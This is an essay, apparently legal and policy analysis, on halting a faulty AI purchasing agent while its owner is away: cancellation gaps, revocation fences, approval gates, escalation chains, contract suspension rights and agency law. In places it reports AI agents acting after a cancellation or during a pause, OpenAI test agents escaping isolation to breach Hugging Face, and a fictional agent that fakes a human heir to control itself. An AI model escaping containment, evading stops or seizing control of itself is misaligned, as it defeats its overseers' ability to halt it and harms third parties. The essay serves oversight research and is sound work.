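An agent can be halted fastest when one company runs both the model and the machines around it. OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a central system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that this system connects to every research job that runs a model, including agents in training and under evaluation, and that model output stops if the system goes down. A breakdown should therefore not leave agents running with nobody able to halt them.

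The 35 seconds run from the decision to intervene until the model's output stops. They exclude the time it takes to notice a fault, and tool calls made before the output stops may still take effect. At the pace of the five agents in Deochake's heartbeat test, 35 seconds is long enough for 140 calls.

OpenAI describes the system as covering its research infrastructure, so an importer whose agent used an OpenAI model could not count on it. At least three outside companies hold the importer's controls: the lab, the bank and the freight firm. Each would have to learn of the problem over a weekend and decide to act.

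### Why cancelling, killing and revoking are not enough

Most people trying to stop an agent would cancel its task, kill its process or revoke its token. All three are worth doing, but each is incomplete.

Cancelling is often only a request. A2A is a protocol that agents from different companies use to hand tasks to one another, and the importer's agent could have used it to instruct the freight firm's. According to *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing faults in groups of agents, A2A has no command to cancel everything, so an operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one at a time. The other side attempts each cancellation, "but success is not guaranteed". Zhu and Wang think this is the right design, because it may already be too late to call remote work back. The person cancelling should therefore treat an acknowledgement as a sign that the other side received the request, and look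 elsewhere for proof that the work has stopped.

Killing an agent's process shows only that one program has ended. The agent's authority may remain in remote tasks, timers, queued messages and credentials it gave to helpers.

Revoking a token can stop an agent from using services that the person giving the order has never contacted. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software access to accounts, a client can ask the server that issued a token to invalidate it. But the agent may already have used the token to obtain another one, and a service may rely on an approval it stored earlier. For example, a bank that has accepted a payment may never check the token again.

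Zhu and Wang's case of the queued message and the reservation shows that taking all three steps can still fail. In the importer's version, a colleague of the owner takes all three on Friday night and confirms each one. On Saturday, a worker program at the freight firm picks up a message the agent left in the firm's queue and turns a reservation with a carrier into a binding booking. Doing this requires neither the token nor the importer's server, so nothing the colleague did prevents it.

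### Late actions inside the agent's own program

Even a stop that reaches the agent's program can miss work in progress. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the programs that surround AI models, sets out the requirements for a complete stop: no new tool call or model request may start, requests for approval must close, and helpers must stop too. If a stop arrives while the program is waiting to retry something, the program may treat it as a failure and try again.

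In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) measured how well six common toolkits for building agents carry out a stop: LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK, CrewAI, and the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph. Khan wrote very small test programs that used no AI model, so that any failure had to come from the toolkit. Each tool logged when its action became irreversible, and Khan compared that time with when the caller learned that the run had been cancelled.

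In all six toolkits, an action could still take effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. In the Python toolkits, the late actions came from tools running on a separate thread, which the cancellation did not interrupt. Three of those toolkits stopped the same kind of tool cleanly when Khan wrote it as ordinary asynchronous code. Whether a cancellation works can therefore depend on a programming detail that the person giving the order cannot see.

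Khan considers these late actions less serious than a flaw in how toolkits pause, because a cancellation lets through only the action in progress. A proxy who is unsure about a fault might prefer to pause the agent until the owner lands. Five of the six toolkits can pause for a person's approval before an action, but in all five the pause held up only its own branch of the work, and an action running alongside it went ahead. In 1,000 random LangGraph workflows that Khan generated, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the pause took place during it, and none of the 694 scheduled for later did.

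Khan then connected four AI models to LangGraph and ran each one 300 times on tasks chosen to trigger this fault. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action took place while the program was waiting for approval. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these and DeepSeek for none. This happened whenever a model issued the calls together. Because of how the tasks were chosen, the overall rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. On an independent customer-service benchmark, the models mostly took consequential steps one at a time. But when Khan set tasks with two consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying people, GPT-4o issued both at once in all 500 runs. Newer models may behave differently, but they would run on toolkits with the same weakness.

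Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must release each action before the action can affect the outside world. It holds actions that need approval, refuses rejected or repeated ones, and refuses all further actions from a cancelled run. With SoundGate in place, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs, and each write took about a millisecond longer.

The gate works only if every tool goes through it. A tool that a developer forgets to connect acts unchecked. Khan reduces this risk by having the operating system block the tools' network access to anything except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error, which somebody is likely to notice.

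A gate like this could help the importer if the gate ran on a machine that stayed on. A colleague could cancel the purchasing run on Friday night, and the gate would refuse the run's remaining actions on Monday. But each SoundGate cancellation covers only one run. If the importer's program wakes at 06:00 and starts a new run under a new identifier, the third set of duplicate orders still goes out. To prevent that, the stop has to apply to the permission that all the runs rely on.

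### Closing every route in order

Zhu and Wang's protocol acts on that permission. It gives a version number to each *root*, their term for the original grant from which an agent and its helpers get their authority. For example, the importer's grant to its purchasing agent might be at version 7.

Whoever keeps the record of grants first retires version 7 and moves the counter to 8. Nobody can then use version 7 to issue a token, delegate a task or widen an existing permission, and version 8 gives the agent no authority until someone makes a fresh grant. The same entry fixes the list of services where the agent's work could have an effect and the list of messages already travelling between them. The freeze on new grants comes first because an agent that could still delegate during the shutdown would keep adding to the work that others have to stop.

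Existing tokens and tasks may still work at this point, and a request sent earlier can still reach the bank and succeed. So each receiving service installs a fence that refuses every later request made under version 7. The service uses the order of its own log to determine which requests came before the fence, so companies don't have to compare clocks. Requests accepted before the fence stay accepted, but the service must produce a signed receipt for each one.

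Messages in transit need separate treatment. Suppose the freight firm's system reports an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a booking request, and the carrier's system reports an empty incoming queue just before the request arrives. Both reports are true, but neither includes the request. The protocol therefore gives every message a unique identifier and requires a record that the recipient accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. Counting messages would not be enough, because one missing message and one duplicate would cancel out.

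Finally, each service sends a signed report, and a program combines the reports into one of three answers:

- **Stopped:** every service on the list has its fence, and all work under version 7 has ended, moved to another valid permission or received a receipt.
- **Not stopped:** the reports prove that something is still live, such as an open task.
- **Undetermined:** evidence is missing or contradictory, and nothing proves that work is still live.

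If the bank reports an open task and the freight firm does not reply, the answer is "not stopped", because proof that the agent is still working outweighs missing evidence. If the bank reports no open tasks and the freight firm does not reply, the answer remains "undetermined" however long everyone waits. This rule is sensible for a stop order because a company in trouble may be slow to reply for the same reason that its systems are still running.

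### How Zhu and Wang tested the protocol

Zhu and Wang built a working version and ran it through 17 scenarios, all of which ended as they had specified in advance. In some of them, a worker program scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway. These late actions went through without a fence and failed with one.

The worker had scheduled its action before anyone intervened, whether or not there was a fence, so differences in timing do not explain the result. The fence also held in one run where the system restarted after installing it, and in another where a second process was still working from an old copy of the records.

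A separately written checker agreed with the outcome of all 17 scenarios. It also rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately corrupted. They had recalculated the digital fingerprints to match the altered records, so the checker could detect the corruption only by finding events that contradicted one another or broke the protocol's rules.

The suite is small, its authors built it themselves, and it contacted no live bank, cloud service or other provider. The results are good evidence that the rules work as software and that the fence is mainly responsible for refusing late actions. They do not show whether real companies could install such fences, or how long a shutdown across several companies would take.

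### Helpers that also work for someone else

The freight firm's agent also books transport for other customers. Shutting it down because the importer's permission had ended would strand the goods of customers who had nothing to do with the fault. But if left running, the agent might finish the importer's job using its permission to work for someone else.

Zhu and Wang deal with this by recording which permission each piece of work relies on. Suppose the importer and a furniture maker have both authorised the same container booking, and either authorisation would be enough. If the booking relies on the importer's, the freight firm can switch it to the furniture maker's, provided that the new permission is current, the work stays exactly the same and the firm records the switch. If the booking needs both customers' authorisation, perhaps because they are splitting the cost, it cannot go ahead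 with only one. Having other customers is never enough by itself to let the freight firm continue the importer's work.

A related problem is to work out which agents should lose their authority when someone withdraws a single link in a delegation chain. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat the chain as a graph *G*, with an arrow from each party that grants authority to the party that receives it. Let reach(*G*) be the set of agents that can trace their authority back to an original source. Withdrawing a link *e* should then affect exactly the agents in

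*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* ∖ {*e*}).

*T* is the set of agents that had a source of authority before the withdrawal and have none after it. Suppose the importer and the furniture maker both instruct the freight agent, which instructs a customs agent. If the importer withdraws its link to the freight agent, both agents still have authority through the furniture maker, so *T* is empty. A system that cuts off everything below the withdrawn link would wrongly stop both.

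A system that can revoke permissions only inside one company fails in the opposite way, by revoking too little. If the importer were the only customer, both agents should lose their authority, but they would keep it because they belong to other firms.

Liu and colleagues tested these methods on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, running each 20 times to produce 500 traces and 2,000 signed delegation records. More than half of the combinations included an agent with several sources of authority. In 320 withdrawals that affected a shared helper with another valid source of authority, VERA always kept the helper, while cutting everything below the withdrawn link always removed it. The method that stayed within one company missed agents in all 880 withdrawals whose effects crossed a company boundary.

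VERA's perfect score is unsurprising, because Liu and colleagues define the right answer with the same rule that VERA uses. The failures of the other two methods are more useful, since both methods resemble the way existing systems revoke permissions. But the 500 traces repeat 25 artificial cases, so they can't show how often shared helpers occur in real businesses.

In an emergency, people often withdraw several permissions at once. If the importer and the furniture maker both withdraw, the freight agent has no authority left. But if a system checks each withdrawal separately, the other customer still counts as supporting the agent each time, so the system stops nothing. This method missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of the combinations that Liu and colleagues sampled on randomly generated graphs. The remedy is to remove all the withdrawn links before working out who still has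 authority.

VERA treats any one valid source of authority as enough, so it would give the wrong answer for the booking that needs both customers. It also relies on other systems to deliver the withdrawal and does not track work that agents have already sent out, so companies would also need something like Zhu and Wang's fences and message records.

### The importer's bank and freight firm

Suppose an authorized person at the importing firm retires version 7 at 22:30 on Friday. The record of grants and the list of services the agent uses must both be on a machine that is running. If both exist only on the branch-office server, nobody can start the protocol before Monday.

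The bank installs its fence at 22:40. From then on, it refuses any new payment request under version 7, including those the program sends after it wakes at 06:00 on Monday. The fence also blocks the payments already waiting if the bank checks the agent's permission again just before its 09:00 payment run. If the bank instead made its final decision when it accepted those payments on Friday, it still issues a receipt for each one and sends the money on Monday.

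In the second case, the combined answer can be "stopped" while payments are still pending. That fits Zhu and Wang's definition, which rules out new commitments but lets earlier ones proceed. An importer could easily misread "stopped" to mean that the money was safe. To keep the money, the importer would have to ask the bank separately to cancel the payments. The receipts would at least identify those payments.

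The freight firm keeps its agent running for other customers, refuses new instructions under version 7 and searches its records for work that depends on that version. Suppose it finds a confirmed booking, a provisional reservation with one carrier and an unanswered request to another. The confirmed booking gets a receipt and stays in place unless somebody cancels it. The first carrier must either release the reservation or install a fence that prevents anyone from confirming it under version 7. The second carrier must report what happened to the request. If it reports that the request is still open, the answer for the whole shutdown is "not stopped".

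Both firms can check only the services they know about. If the purchasing agent opened an account with a new supplier on Thursday and nobody added it to the list, the final answer could be "stopped" while orders to that supplier continued. Zhu and Wang's guarantee holds only if the list is complete. An owner who lets an agent find its own suppliers would need to route every new connection through a system that records it.

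A service on the list may also be unable to give a useful answer. Suppose the second carrier takes bookings through an old system that cannot report what it holds, cannot refuse requests made under a retired permission and sets no deadline after which a request lapses. Zhu and Wang prove that no outside observer can reliably certify such a service as stopped. To the observer, a carrier that has lost the request looks the same as one that will confirm it on Monday morning, so the observer can safely report only "undetermined".

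An enforced deadline could change the answer to "stopped" by Sunday night without anyone contacting the importer's agent, if the carrier automatically dropped unconfirmed requests after 48 hours and could prove that it did. Otherwise, someone would have to phone the carrier and confirm that it had refused the booking. The fences at the bank and the freight firm would keep working in the meantime, so the caller would have only one uncertain booking to settle.

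## Who may give the order when the owner is absent?

Retiring the importer's grant on Friday night requires authority, and the owner is on a plane. The owner may have named a proxy before leaving. If not, the bank or the lab may have a contractual right to act alone, and the general law sometimes protects people who look after an absent person's affairs without being asked. A proxy who has to rely on the general law is in a much weaker position than one the owner named.

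### Naming a proxy in advance

Agency law already allows a named proxy. A *legal agent* is a person or company that acts for another, the *principal*, with the principal's consent and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, gives a legal agent a duty to obey lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated by the principal". If a human buyer placed the importer's orders, the owner could tell the buyer to take instructions from a colleague for the weekend.

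A program owes no such duty, so the owner has to record the colleague's power wherever she might need to use it, which means with the keeper of the record of grants, at the bank and in the account at the lab. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) mention one ready-made role, the administrator of a business workspace, who may be able to suspend other users' access to it. Making the colleague an administrator is quick, but on some plans she might also be able to open and delete other people's content, which is far more power than she needs to stop one agent.

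A grant written for the purpose can be narrower.

| Question | A workable answer for the importer |
|---|---|
| Which agent? | The purchasing agent, under version 7 of its grant and any later version |
| Which measures? | Holding payments and refusing new orders; retiring the whole grant only if a second named person agrees |
| On what condition? | The owner has not answered two calls and a message within 20 minutes |
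| For how long? | The power lasts until the owner is back in contact; a stop lasts until somebody with authority lifts it |
| Can the proxy pass the power on? | No, but the grant names a second person to try |
| Can the proxy restart the agent? | No |

The grant needs separate end dates for the proxy's power to stop the agent and for any stop the proxy orders. If both ended when the owner came back into contact, the owner's phone reconnecting at an airport on Sunday could release the purchases before anyone had looked at them.

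The condition is harder to write because a bank clerk cannot verify that the owner is in the air, and a phrase such as "if the owner is unavailable" invites a dispute when time is short. For a mild measure like holding a payment, the owner might do better to drop the condition, since they can release the payment after landing. Conditional grants already exist in law. According to the American Law Institute, a written instrument can create authority that begins only when the principal loses the capacity to act.

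Restarting an agent should require separate permission because a mistaken restart sets a faulty agent running again. *An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols* (Okutomi, 2026), a discussion draft posted with the IETF, requires fresh authorisation before anyone resumes or takes over a paused action. Under the draft, a person who delegates a task remains responsible for it. Similarly, under agency law, a legal agent needs authority to appoint a substitute and is responsible to the principal for what the substitute does.

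The supplier also has to be able to find the proxy. Okutomi keeps people out of the directories that agents search. Instead, someone who has agreed to be contacted can give out a link to a relay service. The link works only for one purpose and period, and doesn't reveal a phone number. The importer could print such a link on every purchase order.

Some employees may already have the authority to give the order. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a legal agent's authority includes whatever the agent reasonably understands to be necessary for their task. A purchasing manager could probably halt duplicate orders on that basis, but a temporary warehouse worker probably could not. The bank may still refuse the manager's instructions if the account agreement does not name her as someone who can give them.

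### A line of succession

The colleague may be unreachable too. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes a procedure for when one person after another fails to answer. When an agent needs a human decision, a supervising component outside the agent blocks its pending changes and sends a signed request to the first person on an ordered list. The component accepts a decision only if someone on that list has signed it with their registered key.

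That person can approve the action, approve it with limits, substitute a different action, authorise extra resources, ask for more time or terminate the agent's session. Approval does not permit an action that the system's policy forbids. Anyone who terminates a session must record a safety reason, and the component then revokes the agent's permission.

Each person gets at least 60 seconds to respond. They can ask for more time once, and the extension cannot exceed the original limit. If the request cannot reach them, it moves to the next person at once. If it reaches them and they do not answer, the next person must receive it within 30 seconds of the deadline. For *n* people with time limits of *t*₁ to *t*ₙ seconds, the list therefore runs out after at most

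*T* = 2(*t*₁ + … + *t*ₙ) + 30(*n* − 1) seconds,

provided that no new problem extends the request. With three people and 15 minutes each, that is 91 minutes if everyone asks for more time and then goes quiet, or 46 minutes if nobody responds at all. An owner who wants a decision within half an hour needs a shorter list or shorter limits.

The system's designers must decide in advance what the system does when nobody responds. If one person doesn't respond in time, the component can try the next person, suspend the work, terminate the session or, for some low-value actions, approve them automatically. If nobody on the list responds, it can only suspend or terminate, and it suspends unless the designers chose otherwise. This is a sensible default for a purchasing agent, because a suspended order can still go ahead on Monday.

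However, HEM is for an agent that needs a decision, so the supplier could not use it to order a halt. Only the supervising component can open a request, for example because the agent is unsure or has crossed a set threshold. Even the colleague at the top of the list could not order a termination unprompted, because every decision must carry the identifier of an open request. A person can still end the session indirectly if another part of the system marks the agent's overall mission as suspended, because the supervising component must then ask a person to confirm how to end it.

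The importer could still use Sato's ordered list and deadlines for a channel that takes fault reports from outsiders. Sato leaves two questions to a later document, and both matter for a proxy: what people on the list must do, including what happens if they never respond, and who has the authority to revoke.

### Suspension rights in contracts

If nobody on the list answers, the companies that serve the agent may have the right to suspend service themselves. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company may suspend a business customer if it reasonably believes that its services are under attack or at risk, that the customer is breaking the law or Anthropic's rules, or that continuing service would be illegal or much more expensive. It may also do so if a supplier cuts off something the service needs.

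Ordering too much stock is not one of these grounds for suspension. If the importer's lab had similar terms, it could investigate the supplier's complaint, but it probably couldn't suspend the account over an order duplicated by honest mistake. Where the right to suspend applies, it works well for a customer who can't be reached, because Anthropic only has to make reasonable efforts to give written notice. To end the contract for convenience, it must give 30 days' notice, and a formal notice takes effect only on receipt.

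Consumer terms can be broader. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), an entry in an archive of companies' terms, records a clause in which OpenAI reserves the right to suspend access if someone's use could harm the company, its users "or anyone else". "Anyone else" might well include a supplier left with unwanted stock. OpenAI may also remove custom agents that businesses configure inside ChatGPT, at any time, for any reason and without notice.

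The same terms make users responsible for overseeing their agents as closely as the task warrants. Users must also monitor their payment accounts and promptly report errors to the bank. An owner whose agent spends money during a long flight could find this difficult without a proxy.

A company with a right to suspend does not have to use it. Companies write suspension clauses mainly to protect themselves, and a supplier who is not a party to the contract usually cannot make them act. Cloud hosts' terms tend to follow the same pattern, allowing suspension for security threats, illegal use or unpaid bills.

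The bank's position is more delicate because it already acts for the importer. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out a customer's valid payment instruction promptly, without judging whether the payment is wise. The bank has more room to pause when it has reason to suspect that someone acting for the customer is defrauding them, but a duplicate order is a mistake rather than fraud. Without a contractual right to hold disputed payments, the bank takes a risk if it delays one on the supplier's word. The importer could remove most of that risk by agreeing with the bank in advance that a named colleague, or a supplier disputing its own order, can trigger a short hold.

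Giving companies a very broad right to exclude agents can also discourage investment. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a bargain between a user, an agent provider and a platform. If the platform can shut out any automated user, it can demand a larger share of the gains once the others have paid to build their systems. The others expect this, so they invest less. But if users have an unconditional right to bring agents, the agent provider spends too little on safety, because some of the harm falls on other people.

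Zhang and Xu favour a middle course in which a platform may not refuse an agent merely for being automated, provided the agent meets published standards. These include clear authorisation, a way to revoke it and auditable records. Their simulations illustrate the argument and do not estimate the effects in any real market. A reachable proxy would be a natural addition to their standards. If neither the owner nor the proxy answered, the agent could lose its protection against refusal until one of them did.

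### A kill switch in the contract

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes contracts that software can enforce directly. Under its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a registry links each agent to the person or company legally responsible for it. The contracts list events that end the agent's authority, such as a breach, an instruction from the responsible person, a binding ruling or the agent copying itself without registration. Any of these events triggers a "legal kill switch", in which a control service withdraws the agent's credential and every credential derived from it, then notifies the software that checks requests for the other parties.

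A clause written in advance might help the importer, depending on how it is drafted. The responsible person cannot give an instruction on Friday night, but a clause that treated two identical orders within a day as a breach could work without one. A spending ceiling would not be enough if each order fell below it. The paper acknowledges that a clause written in advance can omit something that later matters.

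The time a contract allows for fixing a breach can also delay the stop. AULA enforces any such period before revocation takes effect. If the supplier reports the breach at 22:00 on Friday and the importer has 48 hours to fix it, revocation takes effect at 22:00 on Sunday, before the server's restart and the bank's payment run. If the importer has 72 hours, revocation comes after both. Until then, the freight firm's agent can keep booking. A better contract, which AULA allows, would narrow the agent's permissions immediately and apply the waiting period only to full revocation.

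AULA is still a design. It still needs a detailed specification for the protocol that agents would use to prove their authority to one another, and a simulation to test the architecture. Its advantage over ordinary suspension terms is that the parties agree on the grounds together, so the importer's suppliers could negotiate for a clause that protects them.

### Who has to know that authority has ended

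An owner who withdraws an agent's authority may still be responsible for what the agent does next. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal can revoke a legal agent's authority even after promising not to, with a few exceptions, but the revocation takes effect only when the legal agent has notice of it. Authority also ends when circumstances should lead the legal agent to conclude that the principal would no longer consent. A human buyer who read the supplier's message on Friday night would probably have to stop buying at once, even without hearing from the owner.

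*Apparent authority* separately protects outsiders. If the owner has led a supplier to believe that someone may place orders, the owner stays bound as long as that belief is reasonable. Statutes contain similar rules. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances That Terminate Agency Not Coupled With Interest* (2023), revocation, death and incapacity end an agency only for people who have notice of them. An Ohio provision on powers of attorney, reproduced in Trellis' *Termination of power of attorney or agents authority*, protects people who act in good faith without actually knowing that the authority has ended.

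These rules do not apply neatly to software. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook on agency law that a machine or computer program cannot be a legal agent, and *Law at the Speed of AI* takes the same view. Perez adds that scholars applying agency law to AI have paid little attention to stopping an AI agent, including who may order the stop and on what evidence.

The rule on notice to the agent makes little sense for a program. Applied literally, it would delay the importer's revocation until the server resumed on Monday and read the message, defeating the purpose of acting on Friday. It is more natural to treat the agent as a tool whose permission the owner can withdraw without notifying it. A human buyer's duty to notice that something is wrong also has no equivalent for a program, which keeps using its token until somebody withdraws the token, even if the mistake would be obvious to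 a person.

The protection for outsiders is easier to extend to AI agents, because it depends on what the owner led those outsiders to believe. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that an owner who has presented an AI agent as authorised remains bound to anyone who deals with it in good faith and without notice that its authority has been revoked. Courts could reach that result without treating the program as a legal agent, since the owner chose to let it place orders in the firm's name.

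A proxy who revokes the importer's grant at 22:30 should therefore also write to the bank, the freight firm and every supplier with an open order. A supplier who hears nothing and accepts one of the agent's orders on Saturday may be able to hold the importer to it. This would be harder for the supplier who reported the duplicates, because that supplier already doubted they were genuine. Under AULA, a contract can treat a revocation as notice to the parties as soon as it enters the record. The record's effect on anyone else would depend on legislation.

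### Helping an absent owner unasked

If the owner named nobody and no contract gives anyone a right to act, a person who steps in is an uninvited helper. Common-law courts, including those in England and most of the United States, are wary of such helpers. In the English case *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance* (1886), Lord Justice Bowen wrote that liabilities "are not to be forced upon people behind their backs".

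*Agency of necessity* is a narrow exception. It gives someone the authority to act for an absent owner in an emergency if they could not get instructions in time, the act was reasonably necessary to protect the owner's interests, and they acted in good faith for the owner's benefit. Courts have mostly applied it to people already in charge of the owner's property, such as ships' captains and carriers.

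Two railway cases show how strict the conditions are. In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), nobody collected a horse at its destination, so the railway put it in a stable and recovered the cost from the owner. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway sold a delayed load of tomatoes before they spoiled. The court ruled against the railway because it could have contacted the owner first.

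Many civil-law countries, including France and Germany, have a more generous doctrine called *negotiorum gestio*, Latin for "the management of affairs". The French Civil Code applies it to a person who knowingly and usefully manages someone else's affairs without a duty to do so, and without the owner's knowledge or opposition. The helper must take reasonable care and carry on until the owner can take over. Under German law, it matters whether the help fits the owner's interests and their actual or presumed wishes. The helper must tell the owner as soon as practicable and, unless delay would be dangerous, wait for their decision.

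| Helper | Agency of necessity | *Negotiorum gestio* |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Weak, because it has none of the importer's property in its care and has its own interest in the sale | Plausible, because it has no duty to step in, and French law allows a helper to have a personal interest |
| Freight firm | The best fit of the three, because it is a carrier already arranging the importer's transport | Doubtful where its contract already covers unclear instructions |
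| Bank | Possible, because it already holds the importer's money, but hard to square with its duty to pay promptly | Doubtful, because the account agreement already governs most of what it does |

*How the importer's three counterparties might fare. These are judgements from the general rules, since the doctrines grew up around goods, ships and neighbours' property.*

An existing relationship helps a carrier claim necessity, but under *negotiorum gestio* an existing duty may mean that the helper was only performing that duty. A freight firm operating in both France and England might therefore need a different justification in each country for the same pause.

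Timing weakens all three claims. A flight that leaves on Friday evening will normally land by Saturday evening, so the bank has little reason to cancel payments due at 09:00 on Monday when it can wait and call the owner. The freight case is a more convincing emergency because the firm's agent may make binding bookings overnight, but the firm should still try the importer's office and any emergency number before relying on either doctrine. If the importer had named a proxy who was awake and easy to find, the firm would have much the same problem as the railway that sold the tomatoes.

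The help must also be proportionate. Pausing new bookings for a few hours protects the importer with little disruption and leaves the decision to the owner. The freight firm cannot tell whether a second order is deliberate or a mistake, so cancelling confirmed bookings could strand goods the importer wanted.

Neither doctrine would let the supplier command anyone else. The supplier could ask the bank to hold the payments, but the bank could refuse. The supplier might have a defence or a claim for expenses afterwards. German law does not give the helper power to bind the owner to a third party. The supplier's safest step is to delay the second shipment and ask the importer to confirm it.

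### When the owner is dead or bankrupt

If the owner has died, the person they named may have lost the power to act for them. A named proxy is normally the owner's legal agent, and under the American Law Institute's rules, an individual owner's death ends that authority once the legal agent learns of it. If the importer were a sole trader, the colleague could lose her power to stop the purchasing agent when she learned of the owner's death, even though the program would still have its token.

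Bankruptcy can also end a legal agent's authority. BCLI's *Termination of Agencies*, a law-reform report from British Columbia, discusses a statute that listed bankruptcy with death, disability and revocation as events that do so. The report criticised the list as incomplete, partly because it left out the dissolution of a company.

Usually an executor or administrator takes over a dead owner's estate, and an insolvency official takes over a bankrupt firm's property. If the law treats the agent as property, as *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) does in a hypothetical case about an "Orphan AI", the agent would go to them with everything else. But appointing them can take weeks, and they may not know that the agent exists. They may also need permission to use the agent's accounts. Anthropic, for example, does not let customers transfer their rights under its commercial terms without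 its written consent.

An owner can plan for this gap. If a limited company appoints the proxy, the proxy keeps their authority after the director dies, because the company still exists. The American Law Institute also recognises a "power given as security", which can survive the death of the person who gave it. This power must protect a property right or secure a duty, so a lender with a claim on the importer's stock might obtain one, but an ordinary colleague could not. The simplest safeguard is a lease that ends the agent's permission unless somebody renews it in person, which works even if nobody knows that the owner has died.

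Agents that run on a blockchain, a shared record kept by thousands of computers that no single company controls, are much harder to deal with. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes agents with their own digital wallets, some with keys that even the person who launched them cannot extract. One such system, Spore.fun, has run since 2024, and its agents issue digital tokens to pay for their computing. If the owner dies, such an agent can keep running as long as it can pay, and if its money runs out, anyone can revive it by adding more.

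Hu and Fangting describe a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. After proof of the owner's death, the heir has a limited period to claim the agent. If the heir does not come forward, verified members of the community vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent becomes common property.

Hu and Fangting then look for ways to defeat their own rules, with help from language models. In one attack, someone bribes witnesses to declare a living owner dead and takes the owner's agents. In another, someone who holds a dead owner's keys hides the death and keeps the profits. The rules also create a motive for murder. Hu and Fangting respond by adding more witnesses, a delay before any transfer and a period in which the supposedly dead owner can object. In the last round, an agent hires people to pass identity checks for it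 and names a fake human as its heir, so that it ends up controlling itself.

This is design fiction, so it can't show how often such frauds would happen, but it suggests that people should have less power over an agent after a report of death than after the estate has passed to an heir. Someone who forged a report could then cause a nuisance by pausing the agent for, say, a week, but could not steal the agent and its wallet. Where nobody can halt the program itself, Hu and Fangting expect control to shift to outside parties, such as digital currency issuers, which can freeze the agent's funds, and websites, which can stop listing its services.

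### Named proxies or any willing helper?

The main argument for accepting stop orders only from named proxies is that outsiders cannot know the owner's plans. The supplier sees two identical purchase orders, but the importer may be stocking up before a price rise, and a named colleague is more likely to know this. The bank can also check a name against a list. Letting anyone stop an agent would help impostors, like the one who talked an agent into shutting down in *Agents of Chaos*, and competitors who want to disrupt a rival. The owner has accepted the risk of a named proxy's mistakes and can choose someone sensible.

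Outsiders are often the first to see the damage an agent is doing. Small firms may never name a proxy, or may name a business partner who is travelling with the owner and is also unreachable. An ownerless agent has nobody who can appoint one. Limiting the power to stop an agent to named proxies would leave these agents running even after an outsider had noticed the damage.

Perez discusses the most open arrangement in common use, the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press. The danger is easy to see and stopping is generally safe, though a sudden halt can injure riders. In February 2026, a man's clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and people walked past him for more than twenty minutes before a transit worker stopped it. He died ten days later. Perez treats this as a rare failure and cites a study in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine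 out of ten public conflicts. Even so, allowing anyone to stop a machine is of little use if the people nearby do not think to do it.

It is harder for a stranger to tell that a purchasing agent is faulty than that a man is trapped, and stopping the agent can hurt other customers. This is a reason to give strangers much less power than named proxies. A supplier's report could lead the bank to hold the disputed payments for a day while it tries to reach the importer's listed contacts. Retiring the grant would still require a named person or a public authority with the legal power to intervene.

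Even a one-day hold would attract false reports, so the bank should limit who can request one. The supplier in this case is unusually credible because it is asking the bank to delay a payment to itself. A request to block payments to another business would need much stronger evidence.

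## When may a government or an injured outsider stop someone else's agent?

A company may usually keep someone else's agent out of its own systems. To stop the agent anywhere else, the company needs help from a court, a regulator or a business that controls something the agent depends on. Governments could also step in on their own initiative, but few have a clear legal power to do so.

### Hugging Face and the unidentified agents

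Self-defence can work even when the defender doesn't know who owns the agent. In July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 joined the attack, according to Perez. Hugging Face stopped them without knowing whose they were.

The agents reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the break-in. Staff closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

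By then Hugging Face knew a great deal about what the intruder had done, because it had used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it.

OpenAI (2026) named its own models on 21 July. Rescana's *OpenAI Autonomous Agent Exploits Hugging Face Data Pipeline* reports that OpenAI found supporting evidence in its logs on 18 and 19 July. It is disputed when OpenAI first made the connection. Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* cites a Reuters report that it took several days. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. Hugging Face clearly acted first, since OpenAI agrees that containment had already begun when the two companies' teams made contact. By Rescana's dates, the agents would have stayed inside for about five more days if a rule had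 required Hugging Face to find their owner before acting.

Hugging Face's measures protected only Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that the agents had also used accounts on four other services, one of them as a relay and another to store data. Hugging Face had no control over those accounts or over the models themselves. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype that had taken part.

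### Blocking an agent and reaching into its machine

The importer's bank is in a similar position when it refuses a payment token, as is a supplier that declines a suspicious order. Each is deciding what its own systems will accept. But the right to block unwanted software is less settled than it may seem. Perez traces it through three American disputes.

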